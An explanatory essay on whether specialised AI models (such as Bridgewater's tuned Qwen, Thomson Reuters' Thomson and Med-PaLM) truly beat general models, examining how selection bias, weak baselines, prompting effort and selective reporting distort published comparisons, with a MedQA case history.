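# Can general AI models beat models specialised for one task, and does selection bias distort the comparison?

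## General models, specialised models and what a comparison between them measures

A general model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data and offers for any task, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers also call these generalist foundation models. A specialised model is a model or product adapted to one field or task, such as legal research or medical questions. Developers of specialised models often report that their models beat general ones at the chosen task. Critics reply that these reports overstate the value of specialising, and that the next general model usually overtakes the specialised one. Both sides could be partly right, and comparisons between the two kinds of model need careful interpretation.

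A result from June 2026 is typical. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to make the judgments its own investors make about documents, such as which news articles matter to a senior professional, which central bank papers point to a change in interest rates, and where the boilerplate in an email begins. Its researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on their investors' judgments. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a post from Thinking Machines, whose training service Bridgewater used, reports that this raised the model's average accuracy over six such tasks from 44.8% to 84.7%. The best general model they tried averaged 78.2% and cost 13.8 times as much to run. Bridgewater picked the tasks and supplied the correct answers, so this was a builder's own test, meaning one that the makers of a competing model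 designed, supplied or ran.

### Making a general model and specialising it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) divides the making of a general model into stages. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and content filters. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

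Almost no one who wants a specialised model pays for all of that. They start from an existing model, called the base model, and do further work on it, called adaptation. Developers often combine several kinds of adaptation. Bengio and colleagues use "base model" only for the raw product of pre-training. For comparisons, it is more useful to let the term mean whatever model the specialised one was made from, which has usually been through post-training already.

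Domain pretraining continues a model's pretraining on a large body of text from one field. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, did this in 2026 to make its model Thomson. According to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson* (2026), the company took the open model Qwen 3.5, aligned its values and behaviour with the company's own, continued training it on proprietary content from services such as Westlaw and Practical Law, and then trained it to work with the company's research tools. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues put the chip costs of the final training run at under $450,000 and the whole development effort at about $40 million.

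Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the target task itself. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes tuning Qwen 3.5 27B to sort documents under a fixed scheme of 51 security subcategories. The tuned model scored 8.7 percentage points higher on the broad categories than the same model with a good prompt, and 29.2 points higher on keeping to the list of subcategories. General models trailed the tuned one by 15 to 20 points, partly because models such as GPT-5 made up subcategory names.

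Bridgewater trained Qwen on the task with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its answer matched the investors'. A standard version of this raised Qwen's score from 44.8% to 73.5%. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the training method, such as switching between the six tasks from batch to batch and penalising the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version.

Retrieval and product engineering change what surrounds the model, not its parameters. Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model with the question. C3 AI, a business software company, has an in-house programming framework that does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that retrieval alone gave a pass rate of 11% on the company's internal coding test. With agents and tools added, general models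 reached about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

### Three things that people call specialised

Much confusion comes from using the word "specialised" for a tuned copy of a general model, a product built around a general model, and a network designed for one kind of data.

The Thomson and Bridgewater models are copies of base models with parameters changed by tuning. The original base models still exist, so anyone with access to one can run it on the same test as its tuned copy and see what the tuning added.

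A legal or clinical assistant that looks up documents and passes them to GPT or Claude may use the same general model it is being compared with. If so, any difference in score comes from the documents and the engineering, and the natural control is that general model with the same documents or with ordinary web search. The vendor can also replace the underlying model when a better one comes out, so the product's score can rise as general models improve.

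AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Evo 2, which researchers trained on genomes, belong to neither group. Neither was built from a general language model, so there is no base model whose score researchers can subtract from theirs. Researchers have to compare them with a language model that reads the data as text, or with older statistical methods, and the result depends heavily on which they choose. How to classify the two systems is also open to dispute. Bengio and colleagues list both as general-purpose AI, on the grounds that scientists can adapt them to many different tasks within biology.

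### Benchmarks, baselines, elicitation and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A baseline is the model that a new model is compared with, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. On a benchmark of legal work from the legal AI company Harvey, Chen and colleagues gave Thomson 85.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 86.9. Thomson was therefore about 30 points ahead of one leading general model, Gemini, and about one point behind another, Claude.

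Elicitation is the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, worked examples, tools or extra reasoning time. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators who do too little elicitation miss abilities the model has. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, they overfit and the score comes out too high. The guide therefore recommends separate sets of questions for exploring, for tuning the prompt and for the final score.

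In the Bridgewater study, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% with a prompt that only stated the task. Instructions from the firm's experts and some reframing of the tasks raised them to the mid-70s. Had the team stopped at the plain prompt, its reported lead would have been about 35 points instead of 6.5. No choice of prompt is neutral, since even an identical prompt for every model may suit one and handicap another. The network's guide therefore recommends choosing the prompt according to what the evaluator wants to learn.

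Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, which inflates its score. It can favour either kind of model, because general models train on huge collections of web text that include public benchmarks, and specialised ones may train on their field's standard question sets. One remedy is to withhold the test data from developers, as in a programme that the US standards agency NIST announced in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*).

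### What the gap is made of

Call the specialised model's score S, the score of its base B, and the score of the general rival G, all on the same test. The gap that people report is S − G. It splits into two parts:

S − G = (S − B) + (B − G)

S − B is what the adaptation added, and B − G is the difference between the base and the rival before the adaptation. Separating the two changes how published results look. The table does this for Bridgewater's tasks and three of Thomson's results, with all figures in points.

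| Test and general rival | B | S | G | Gap (S − G) | Adaptation (S − B) | Base against rival (B − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater's six tasks, best general model (Thinking Machines) | 44.8 | 84.7 | 78.2 | +6.5 | +39.9 | −33.4 |
| Average of all benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 (Chen and colleagues) | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 | −1.0 | +5.5 | −6.5 |
| Stanford LegalBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Chen and colleagues) | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 | −2.0 | +3.5 | −5.5 |
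| Harvey's legal benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Chen and colleagues) | 70.6 | 85.7 | 55.5 | +30.2 | +15.1 | +15.1 |

On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, a general model without any legal tuning beat Thomson, Thomson Reuters's specialised model, even though legal training had raised Thomson's score by 3.5 points over its base model. On Harvey's benchmark, Thomson won by a wide margin, but its base model already had half of that lead before Thomson Reuters trained it.

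Competent tuning should also make S at least as high as B on the target task, because a developer can test each version of the model on held-out examples, keep the best one, and ship the original base if none improves on it. If the general model still wins, G must exceed B by more than the adaptation added. This usually means that a newer or larger base model beat an adapted version of an older or smaller one. It does not show that the adaptation was worthless, or how the same adaptation would have affected the winner. Bridgewater's team, like most, tuned only its own model. Finding the general model's score after adaptation takes a two-by-two design, which tests both models before and after adaptation.

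The split is approximate, because B also depends on elicitation. Bridgewater's team did not specify the prompt behind Qwen's 44.8%. If it was plain, a better prompt would have recovered some of the 39.9 points credited to training. The 8.7-point gain in the security study is a cleaner measure of the gain from training, because the base model there had a proper prompt.

The value of adapting a model also depends on the setting. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark on which models write the conclusions of medical meta-analyses, compared Google's Gemma with MedGemma, a version tuned for medicine. When both worked from memory, AI judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher. When both had the source material in front of them, neither the judges nor human experts found a significant difference. Much of what the tuning had added was recall of medical knowledge, which retrieval can also supply.

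### When tuning makes a model worse

Tuning normally helps. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), a study of small Llama, Qwen and Phi models, found that it generally improved performance on medical tasks. But the floor under S depends on competent tuning and on a test that matches the target, and either condition may not be met.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had tuned on medical text. The general model scored 76.1% and the tuned one 74.1% at choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, a difference that could be due to chance. At deciding whether a word in a patient record was jargon, they scored 58.8% and 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%. There were 368 items that only the tuned model got wrong, and in 367 of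 them it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. It was also overconfident. Keng and Sun closed the gap by reweighting the tuned model's internal components without retraining it, which suggests that the tuning had skewed how the model used its knowledge but had not removed it. Both tests are newer than UltraMedical, so its makers cannot have tuned it for them. A model tuned for medicine in general need not improve at every task that involves medical terms.

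Bad training data is a more common cause. Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors who were not finance experts, and models trained on them did poorly. The team found that many of the labels were wrong. It then sent its own experts only the items where a trained model disagreed with the label, which kept down the cost of expert time. The other standard failure is overfitting, in which a model sees a small set of examples too many times and starts to memorise them, so its score on new examples falls. Developers can detect this by testing the model on examples held back from training.

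Forgetting is different, because it damages abilities outside the target task. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters' early attempts at light fine-tuning improved the target tasks but made other capabilities worse. The company designed its later method to prevent this, and mostly succeeded, but Thomson's coding score still fell from its base model's 43.9 to 39.9 and its factuality score from 76.2 to 73.7. Such losses don't lower the floor on the target task, but they matter when the benchmark or the customer's work is broader than what the developer trained for.

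### Why the answer matters

Forrester's *The Market Is Finally Making Fine Tuned Models Happen* lists Thomson Reuters, Harvey, the insurer Travelers, the marketing software firm Optimizely and the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra among the companies that have recently released their own adapted models. Whether these models are worth the money depends on which part of the gap is large and how long it lasts. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, a *Financial Times* column in Arabic translation, argue that past claims of parity usually meant parity with an earlier generation of general models. For example, Harvey tuned the Chinese open model Kimi 2.6 and reached the level of the leading models at an eleventh of the cost, but days before the results came out, Anthropic released a new Claude Opus that retook the lead. Harvey's model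 was still cheaper, which may be enough reason for many buyers to choose a specialised model.

Bridgewater's case may turn out differently, since its advantage rests on private judgments that outside developers cannot collect. Its team also found that GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on these tasks and cost 43% more, so newer general models were not closing the gap, at least over that interval. A company's investment also outlasts any one model if the company can repeat its adaptation on each new base model. Chen and colleagues say that most of Thomson's $40 million went into reusable research and infrastructure.

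When a tuned model beats GPT or Claude on some task, the result often shows only that the general models did not do the task with the prompts and tools they had at the time, not that they cannot do it. Bridgewater's 50% and mid-70s scores, for example, came from the same general models. A general model's win is just as easy to over-read, because the losing model may be small and two years older. Published results also carry selection bias, which means that the comparisons people see are not a fair sample of those that someone could have made. Measuring a single score more carefully does not remove this bias.

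## Why selection can make specialised models look better than they are

The argument about selection bias goes roughly as follows:

1. A team builds a specialised model where it has data, where a benchmark exists to measure the result, and where it expects to win.
2. It compares its model with the general models available at the time, and it decides how hard to work on getting good answers out of them.
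3. If its model wins, the team publishes the result. If its model loses, the team may train it some more, drop the project or leave that test out.
4. Readers therefore see mostly wins. They conclude that specialised models also win on tasks nobody has tested, and that they will go on winning after the next general model comes out.

Specialised models can look better than they are without anyone cheating. A team that has spent a year on a medical model will be better at prompting it than at prompting GPT, and a company has little reason to publicise a test in which its model did worse.

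No single text seems to set out the whole argument. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) come close in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, where they warn that researchers who present a new model usually pick the competitors, re-score those competitors themselves, and can choose which benchmarks to report. Other researchers have made the remaining points, often about fields other than language models.

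The argument involves four choices: which task to test, which general model to compare against, how much effort to spend on that model, and which results to report. Choosing tasks and results affects which gaps people see, but doesn't change the size of each gap. Using a weak or badly prompted general model makes the measured gap too large.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. There are many tasks, each with a specialised model and a general one. The true gap on a task is the specialised model's score minus the general model's, measured without error. The true gaps follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ = −3 points and standard deviation σ = 6 points. The general model is therefore better on average, but the specialised model is ahead on about 31% of tasks.

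Tests have a limited number of questions, so each one measures its gap with some error. If that error has mean zero and standard deviation 3, the measured gaps follow a normal curve with mean −3 and standard deviation s = √(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7.

Now suppose that people report only the tasks with a positive measured gap. This cuts off the lower part of the curve, and the mean of what remains, a truncated normal, is

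mean measured gap on reported tasks = μ + s × φ(μ/s) / Φ(μ/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Φ(μ/s) is the share of tasks that people report, about 0.33. The ratio φ/Φ is about 1.10, so the mean measured gap on those tasks is −3 + 6.7 × 1.10 ≈ +4.4.

The true gap on the same tasks is smaller, because a task is more likely to pass the cut when the error favours the specialised model. The formula for the mean true gap has σ²/s, about 5.4, in place of the s in front of the ratio, which gives −3 + 5.4 × 1.10 ≈ +2.9.

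| | All tasks | Reported tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 100% | 33% |
| Mean measured gap | −3.0 | +4.4 |
| Mean true gap | −3.0 | +2.9 |
| Mean true gap after the general model gains 6 points everywhere | −9.0 | −3.1 |

Specialised models lead by an average of 4.4 points in the reported comparisons, but trail by an average of three points across all tasks. About 5.9 points of this 7.4-point difference come from real differences between tasks, and 1.5 come from lucky measurement. Most of the reported wins are therefore real, and the general model is actually as good or better on only about 23% of the reported tasks. However, the 4.4-point lead is neither typical of all tasks nor likely to last. After the general model gains 6 points, the specialised model keeps a true lead on only about a fifth of the reported tasks.

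How long the leads last depends heavily on how much the true gap varies between tasks. If σ is 12 instead of 6, the mean true gap on the reported tasks is +8.2, and the specialised models still lead by 2.2 after the general models make the same 6-point gain. Published leads should therefore last longer if specialising works very well on some tasks and badly on others than if it makes a similar modest difference everywhere.

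### Choice of task

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "task selection bias" for how the choice of tasks can decide which model looks best. It used the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, to rank the models on different subsets of those tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different orderings of the top three. These were not specialised models, but a team that chose its four tasks after seeing the scores could have put any of the six first.

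The problem remains in time series forecasting, where researchers can also choose datasets that suit their models. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) proposes a method for picking a small set of datasets that preserves the ranking a large set would give.

Specialised models are also hard to compare with general ones because their makers often write a new test for the niche. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes this problem for systems that look for security weaknesses by attacking a computer network with its owner's permission. Systems built for one domain reported success rates of 60–96% on benchmarks made for that domain, while general systems reported 15–24% on AutoPenBench, a benchmark that many teams share. But general systems reported 74–92% on purpose-built benchmarks, so most of the specialised systems' apparent advantage could come from easier tests.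 The survey concludes that comparisons across these groups are not valid, so the 74–92% does not show that general systems are just as good.

Teams also choose tasks by how easily they can check the answers. In *ELBench*, a benchmark of models for use in education, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that specialising has lasted best in areas such as competition mathematics, code and clinical diagnosis, where answers are easy to check and developers can train against a clear target. There is no such agreed answer when judging what will help a struggling pupil. If this is correct, the tasks with good benchmarks are also the ones where specialising works best, and a reader who extrapolates from them to the rest of a profession's work will expect too much of specialised models. Jiang and colleagues offer this as an explanation of their results and did not test it separately.

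### Choice of rival

A weak rival can turn a new model's loss into a win, as *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) points out, even though the new model's own score stays the same. For example, Thomson's result on Harvey's legal benchmark was a big win or a narrow loss depending on the rival.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in research papers trail the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with titles that mention language models, and found 112,303. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models and gave numerical results. Gringras and Salahshoor then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one on the market at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, which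 combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points. The lag grew by about 4 points a year, and slow publication adds to it because readers see results months after the tests.

The size of the lag is less certain than its existence. Most papers do not state when the tests were run, so the audit assumes a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that state a date and test a model on the index, the median lag was only 3.5 points. The audit also counts 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 as testing mainly GPT-3.5 or an older model, but only 174 of those 810 name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others say "ChatGPT" without giving a version, which the audit's main rule treats as GPT-3.5. Assigning a version by date instead lowered the median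 lag to 9.0 points.

If teams that compare specialised and general models behave like the researchers whose papers were audited, many specialised models beat a general model that was already out of date. It is unclear how this affects the performance gap, because the specialised model in an old comparison may be a tuned version of an equally old base model. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test whether a newer model would change any paper's result.

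Stronger evidence of unfair comparisons comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method, they judged that 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline.

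The articles made two main mistakes. Some compared machine learning with a standard method that specialists know is slow for that kind of equation. Others compared a fast, rough machine-learning answer with a slow, precise numerical one, although the numerical method can also give a rougher answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method now beat the machine-learning one in seven. Articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller improvements, which suggests that the largest reported improvements deserve the most caution.

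Gringras and Salahshoor audited tests of language models of all kinds, and McGreivy and Hakim audited tests of physics solvers, so neither audit is specifically about comparisons between specialised and general language models. Together they make it plausible that weak rivals are common in such comparisons, but we can't tell from them how common.

### Effort spent on the rival

A team can choose a strong general model for comparison and still run it badly, as Bridgewater's team would have done if it had tested the model only with the plain prompt.

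Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, measured how much this matters for medical models. They compared ten existing medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. When the prompt included worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and examples for each model and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. When it didn't, they searched over formats only. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

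With these precautions, and no worked examples, the medical models won 9.0% of the comparisons on medical knowledge questions, tied 56.2% and lost 34.8%. Jeong and colleagues then repeated the analysis less carefully. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the same prompt to its rival, and counted the higher raw score as the win. The medical models' win rate rose to 74.2%.

Part of that jump arises because raw scores almost never tie, so two equally good models would each "win" about half the time. But the choice of prompt also mattered a great deal. When the prompts included worked examples and only statistically significant wins counted, the medical model Clinical Camel won 54.5% of its comparisons if only its own prompt had been optimised, and none if both models had their own best prompt. On one set of questions, apart from the worked examples, the two models' best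 prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

This is the most direct evidence for the effort filter, since it concerns specialised and general language models. However, it is old for this field, and the models were small. Jeong and colleagues also found a modest real benefit. After both models in each pair received the same further tuning, the medical ones gained 1.6 points on average on knowledge questions.

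Stoltz and colleagues describe a similar problem in seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The papers reported lower scores for the models before the training than other people had already published, and researchers who tried to replicate the results could not find the claimed improvements.

Suppose we add this filter to the worked example, with weak prompts lowering the general model's score by 5 points on every task. People would then report 62% of tasks instead of 33%, with a mean measured gap of +6.1. The mean true gap on those tasks would be only +0.3, so nearly all of the published lead would be an artefact.

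### Choice of what to report

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that authors had left out. In a random sample of articles on machine learning for such equations, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad results. This could mean that machine learning usually works, so they looked for a case in which authors had good reason to think it did not.

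McGreivy and Hakim found a sign of selective reporting in articles on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique known to be much slower than standard methods on this type of problem. Of the 76 articles that claimed a win over standard methods, 61 (80%) gave the speed comparison in the abstract. Of 60 articles on physics-informed networks, five (8%) did, and only seven mentioned the comparison anywhere. They call this evidence, not proof, because unidentified factors might have contributed, but it is hard to think of another explanation for a tenfold difference.

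Literature reviews can repeat this distortion. *Survey of Specialized Large Language Model* (2025) covers healthcare, finance, law, engineering and mathematics, and concludes that specialised models "now consistently outperform" general ones in these fields. If researchers mostly publish results in which specialised models win, a survey of published results will reach this conclusion whether or not it is true of the tasks they left out.

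Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited draw conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class from tests of particular models. This habit does not by itself favour general or specialised models, but it can lead a reader to conclude that general models cannot read legal contracts because one old general model could not.

Some teams publish their losses, as Chen and colleagues did for Thomson, their own company's model. *ELBench* shares some authors with the paper that introduced InnoSpark, an education model, and it ranks the two versions of InnoSpark last overall among nine models. The worked example's assumption that people report only wins is therefore too strict, but publishing a few losses does not remove the bias. If people reported one loss in four, the mean published gap in the example would fall from +4.4 to +0.7, still 3.7 points too high.

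### Replies from the specialised side

A developer can answer that choosing tasks where tuning helps is good engineering. A hospital or bank wants help with particular work, and if the specialised model really beats GPT by 2.9 points there, its average of −3 across all tasks is irrelevant to the purchase. The penetration-testing survey recommends specialised systems for similar reasons, for jobs with a well-defined target and clear limits.

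This reply seems right about the choice of task, which misleads only people who extrapolate to other tasks or to later general models. But it does not justify using a weak rival or poor prompting, because these distort the gap on the task the buyer cares about.

Another reply is that stories of general models catching up are selected too. People looking for specialised models that general ones have overtaken tend to start with the famous early leads. Some of those leads were partly luck, so they would shrink on a second test even if no model had changed. In the worked example, the lead falls from +4.4 to +2.9 on a retest of the reported tasks, and someone who reran the test a year later could mistake those 1.5 points for progress by general models. Leads that lasted are less interesting to report, and nobody has counted them.

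In *ELBench*, Jiang and colleagues state that general models matched or passed the education models within months of their release, through ordinary updates. On practical teaching tasks, the main InnoSpark model scored 87.5, while the best general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 94.6. InnoSpark still beat two of the seven general models on those tasks. However, the comparison is between new general models and a specialised one introduced in 2025, and it includes neither InnoSpark's base model nor a version of InnoSpark made from a newer base. It therefore supports the claim that this model fell behind, but doesn't show whether education training still adds anything.

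Selection can also work in both directions within one field, and two studies of clinical assistants from 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

### Biases that favour general models

General models benefit from some of the same filters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let a few large companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the top score would on average have been about two standard errors above the models' true level by luck alone.

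The large companies also received more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while about 30% went to 83 open-weight models combined. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of them disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

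Contamination can inflate the public benchmark scores of both general and specialised models. Jeong and colleagues had to leave three medical models, all called Med42, out of their knowledge tests because the developers had trained them on those question sets. Developers of general models also report their models' scores on tests they wrote themselves, and those scores deserve the same caution as the ones from Bridgewater's test.

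Evaluators can also fail to get the best out of a specialised model. BioMedGPT, one of the models that Jeong and colleagues tested, lost every comparison on clinical notes when it had to write free-form answers without worked examples. It often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, partly because its makers had published little about how to prompt it. When it only had to choose an answer letter, it won half of the comparisons and lost 37.5%.

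Some studies of general models do not compare them with a specialised model at all. *Prompt engineering paradigms for medical applications* (Zaghir, Naguib and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 78 studies that used hand-written prompts for medical tasks, mostly with ChatGPT. Of these, 64% compared the prompted model only with other prompts. A good score in such a study can look like a success for general models, even though the study did not test whether a tuned model would have done better.

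Finally, general models may have had specialised training that their developers did not announce. Jeong and colleagues note that these developers disclose little about their training data, which may already include medical text, perhaps even the same articles that medical developers use. A general model trained this way would be good at medicine, so its score would be accurate. But its win over a medical model would be weak evidence against medical training, because both models would have received some.

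## Medical exam questions: from Med-PaLM to a test that no longer separates models

General and specialised models have repeatedly overtaken one another on MedQA, a test made of questions from professional medical exams. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, with 12,723 questions in English and about 48,000 in Chinese. A typical question describes a patient, such as a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur, and asks for the most likely cause. The test set contains 1,273 of the English questions, and developers can train on the rest. The best method in 2020 searched medical textbooks before choosing an answer, and got 36.7% right.

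Later papers mostly use a version with four answer options instead of five, so guessing scores 25%. Candidates for the real US licensing exam need about 60% to pass. The table gives the main scores on the four-option version up to 2024. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the sequence shows how each lead arose and how long it lasted.

| Results appeared | Model | Kind | How the team prompted it | MedQA |
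|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | General | Vote over 11 reasoned answers | 67.6% |
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | Specialised | Vote over several reasoned answers | 67.2% |
| March 2023 (paper in May) | Med-PaLM 2 | Specialised | Best of several methods | 86.5% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | General | Five worked examples, answer letter only | 81.4% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | General, with heavy prompting | Vote over five reasoned answers | 90.2% |
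| 2024 | Med-Gemini | Specialised | Web search | 91.1% |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | General | Plain prompt | 96.0% |

### Med-PaLM and the effect of size

Before Google's models, the best MedQA scores came from small models trained on biomedical text. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) lists 50.3% for PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 33.3%. At that size, medical training seemed to add about 17 percentage points.

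Google's general model Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, beat PubMedGPT by another 17 points, but size does not explain all of that lead. Flan-PaLM scored 60.3% with a few worked examples in the prompt and one answer per question. Sampling 11 answers, each with its own reasoning, and taking the most common one added 7.3 points.

Med-PaLM was a version of Flan-PaLM that Google adapted to medicine with only 40 example answers from clinicians. The team kept the model's parameters fixed and trained a short string of extra numbers that goes in front of every prompt. This achieved its aim of improving long answers to questions from the public. Clinicians judged that 62% of Flan-PaLM's answers agreed with medical consensus, compared with about 93% of Med-PaLM's. On MedQA, however, Med-PaLM scored 0.4 points below Flan-PaLM. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language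 Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM as the first model to exceed a passing score on these questions. Flan-PaLM had also passed, without medical tuning, so this milestone is not evidence that the tuning helped.

### March 2023: Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, and a Microsoft-led group published its GPT-4 results six days later. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, deliberately used the simplest prompts they could. GPT-4 received the question and the options and returned a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. It scored 78.9% without worked examples and 81.4% with five random ones. The group also had access to GPT-4-base, the version from before OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, which scored 86.1%.

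Med-PaLM 2 used a newer base model, PaLM 2. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned it mainly on 10,178 MedQA training questions and 182,822 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They also devised a prompting method, ensemble refinement, in which the model writes 11 reasoned answers, uses all 11 to write an improved answer, repeats that second step until it has 33 improved answers, and gives the most common one. With this method, which takes 44 samples per question, the model scored 85.4%. The headline figure of 86.5% came from another version, which they tuned only on MedQA's training questions and did not prepare for answering patients.

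Much of Med-PaLM 2's lead over GPT-4 came from prompting. With five worked examples and no written reasoning, it scored 79.7%, 1.7 points below GPT-4. Its best version beat GPT-4-base by 0.4 points, or five questions out of 1,273.

Singhal and colleagues printed the GPT-4 scores next to their own, with the dates, so readers could see how close the competition was. But their main results do not include PaLM 2 without medical tuning, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point improvement over Med-PaLM came from the tuning and how much from the better base model.

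### How Medprompt works

Eight months after Google's announcement, much of the same Microsoft group took the lead with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. The method, described in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), does not change any of GPT-4's parameters. Its first two steps below happen once, and the others happen for every test question.

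1. A small embedding model turns each MedQA training question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Questions about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. GPT-4 answers each training question and writes out its reasoning. If the answer is correct, the system stores the question, its vector and the reasoning. If it is wrong, the system throws the question away.
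3. The embedding model turns the test question into a vector too, and the system finds its five nearest neighbours among the stored questions. The distance between vectors u and v is 1 − (u · v)/(|u||v|), which is zero when they point in the same direction.
4. GPT-4 receives these five questions with their reasoning and answers, followed by the test question. It then writes its own reasoning and picks an answer.
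5. The system repeats the previous step five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and takes the most common answer. Shuffling matters because models tend to favour certain positions in a list whatever the options are.

The check in the second step is imperfect because GPT-4 can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which the system would then keep as an example.

Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, 3.7 points above Med-PaLM 2. The gap is about 47 questions, too many to explain by chance. With 20 examples and 11 votes, Medprompt reached 90.6%.

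The team ran an ablation, adding the parts one at a time and measuring the change in score. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the worked examples and the shuffled vote added 2.2 points each. These figures are approximate because the parts interact, so adding them in a different order would change how much each one contributes.

In another test, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the reasoning examples clinicians had written for Google's models and 86.9% with its own. Nori and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations, which were longer and more detailed, may suit it better. The earlier GPT-4 study had found little difference between examples picked by clinicians and random ones.

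To guard against overfitting, the team hid a random 20% of each of nine medical question sets until the design was final. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the hidden questions and 90.6% on the others, so there is no sign that the team overfitted its prompts. However, this check cannot rule out that the hidden questions were in GPT-4's training data.

### Is Medprompt a form of specialisation?

Medprompt is adaptation if the term means any work that fits a model to a task. It uses the correct answers to MedQA's training questions, which Google also used to tune Med-PaLM 2. It also needs a preparation run over all those questions and five calls to GPT-4 for each test question. To get the same benefit on its own work, a hospital would need a similar set of questions with reliable answers, as it would for fine-tuning.

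However, nothing in Medprompt is specific to medicine. On eight other exam sets, covering subjects such as law, accounting, electrical engineering and nursing, it improved on a prompt without examples by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets. A general model with Medprompt is therefore better described as a general model with a lot of elicitation and some labelled data.

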